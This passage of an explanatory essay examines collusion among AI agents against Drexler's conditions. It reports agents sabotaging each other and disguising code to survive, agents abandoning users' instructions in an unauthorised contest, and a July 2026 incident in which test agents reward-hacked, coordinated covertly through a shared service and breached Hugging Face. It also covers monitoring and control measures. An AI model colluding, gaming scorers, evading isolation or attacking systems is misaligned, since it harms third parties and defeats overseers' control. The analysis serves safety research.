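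The sellers colluded despite competing because their objectives were only partly opposed. Each wanted the others' customers, but all of them wanted high prices. The same problem can arise when critics check a system's proposals. A critic scored only on finding real faults shares few interests with the system it reviews. But if both score well when the project finishes on time, both have an interest in overlooking a problem.

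### Three copies with conflicting jobs

Conflicting jobs can prevent collusion among copies of the same model, but the result may be no better. Anthropic had three copies of a model each translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times per model.

With every model, the agents soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Without being asked, they shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own code so that it would survive. Fighting for control of a machine and protecting their own work are small-scale versions of the convergent instrumental goals, and here they arose from a narrow job with a definite end.

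Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up their jobs. One agent looked for a performance measure that would appear neutral but favour its own language.

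A truce is clearly better than sabotage, but the contest still meant that agents agreed among themselves to abandon some of their users' instructions and chose an outcome that nobody had authorised.

### The attack of July 2026

On July 7, OpenAI restarted a large set of tests of its models' hacking ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed-off environment. Each agent had to break into one program using one specified flaw. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but they shared an internal service that supplied software, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

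In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed one incident for the evaluator METR and Redwood Research. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas on a message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

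Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so they could have just submitted it. But they had read a paper about the test, and hundreds of them mistakenly believed that a second check would look at how they had obtained the answer. Because of this belief, an ordinary case of reward hacking grew into a much larger research effort to make their cheating look legitimate.

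One agent with an unusually large budget took over its predecessor's notes and began to organise the work, though nobody had appointed it. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. The agents had divided a job that nobody assigned them into subtasks, with one of their own as coordinator.

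This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents were looking for records stored there that might show how the scorer worked. After some of them found a way in on July 11, hundreds stopped what they were doing and helped, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. Most of them stopped running at the same moment early the next day, probably because of an unrelated process. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until July 20.

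### Why the agents helped one another

According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some wanted solutions to their own tasks, or access to computers and accounts that the group could use. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. Großmann quotes one that reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

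Getting stuck was an important cause. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked or deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured those that hesitated. A wish to pass the test doesn't explain this, because an agent interested only in its own score would gain nothing from information that reached the others after it had stopped.

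Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by looking at the answer, so they thought they had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others still put their own task first, including the agent that had proposed one of these experiments, which cancelled its own attempt when it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Having little to lose explains why helping was easy, but not why the agents wanted to help.

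Training is a plausible explanation. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work and share information through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the models learned to do this even where the tool was unavailable. In rare cases during training, agents found notes that other agents had left in shared systems, and they began to cooperate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases rose sharply.

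So selection and collusion can work together. Training selected for a general readiness to help other agents, which made it easy for hundreds of them to cooperate on an aim that no developer had chosen. These agents had bounded tasks but were willing to help with things outside them, which also weakens the reassuring picture of a reward-seeker that cares only about its current episode.

The board served as a shared memory, allowing plans to grow across separate runs, which the agents' limited memory was supposed to prevent. An early agent left a file of findings for a successor with a larger budget, and later agents picked up existing projects. They also copied one another's working habits, such as keeping personal mailboxes, announcing when nobody should touch a shared file, and signing messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

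OpenAI wiped an earlier set of messages from the board when it replaced the shared service on July 6, but new agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first new runs. These agents had inherited nothing from the old board, so it seems more likely that the same models did the same thing again in the same situation than that the most persistent groups had been selected, which is how Anderson sees such episodes. That kind of selection may happen in future.

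### How the conditions held up

The three cases can be compared with Drexler's list of things that ought to make collusion harder:

| Condition | Price fixing | Conflicting jobs | July attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many have to take part | Broken: three to eight sellers | Broken: three agents | Partly met: hundreds joined, but about 50 got the board going |
| It fails unless everyone joins | Met: one seller could undercut the rest | Met: one agent could restart the fight | Broken: the work continued without those that stayed out |
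| Different histories or opposing objectives | Partly met: rivals that all wanted high prices | Partly met: one model, but conflicting jobs | Broken: about 95% were one model, and all had the same kind of test |
| Single decisions and hidden actions | Broken: repeated rounds and public prices | Broken: four hours on a shared machine | Broken once agents could post messages |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Broken | Met at first | Met until agents found the board |

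The July attack fits Drexler's list of when collusion happens, since nearly every condition that should have prevented it was missing or soon failed. His claim that people can readily avoid collusion holds up less well. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, and their actions were nominally hidden from one another, but that protection depended on the security of a service whose purpose was unrelated to communication.

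Having many agents also gave much less protection than simple arithmetic would suggest. As of late August, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. If each of the 533 agents active during the attack had independently had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so was only about 0.5%. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed away, but that didn't stop the others. Anderson adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually willing to take part.

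The other model involved, OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the agents. It joined in too, so using two models from one company is not much of a safeguard. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also cooperated without authorisation. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which they used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs.

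There are good reasons not to treat the attack as typical. The agents were working on hacking tests without many of the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and a large share of their tasks may have been impossible. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and surrounding software it gives to customers could reduce their tendency to break into systems during this test more than a hundredfold. The agents also weren't dividing up a job that a person had assigned. But each had a narrow task, limited resources and its own environment, so the case is directly relevant to whether such limits also keep agents' aims narrow.

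Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on their investigation at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week of activity, and couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Their figures are based on about 1,300 transcripts and nearly all of the board's messages. The agents' motives are harder to establish because the evidence for them comes largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down.

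### Making collusion harder

Much of the Hugging Face investigation depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because there was far too much material for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no specific case of lying, but couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their experience supports Anderson's advice to have a different model do the reviewing.

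Drexler's critics also need the power to halt the work without first persuading the other agents. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that, combined, pointed to the right one. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A critic with only one vote could easily lose in such a group, even if it was right.

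Monitoring can restore some of the protection lost when isolation fails. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight, and the agents in that attack discussed their plans openly. Großmann points to audits that found gaps in monitoring systems already in use, and to research in which agents hid their coordination inside ordinary-looking messages.

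Despite the damage they did, the agents in July had a small aim, which was mostly to pass a test. Anderson expects later groups to have larger aims, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. Goals that require more influence may also spread more readily within a group. The evidence about unsolved tasks supports the first part of this argument, but the second has little support yet, since the group kept its original purpose as it grew.

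Changing how developers train agents to work together might address the cause more directly, but it isn't simple. Agents that defer readily to their peers are easily drawn into someone else's project, while agents trained to resist their peers may treat them as enemies, as the three copies with conflicting jobs did. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began lying, forming illegal cartels and threatening rivals in a simulated business. Anthropic blamed the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either.
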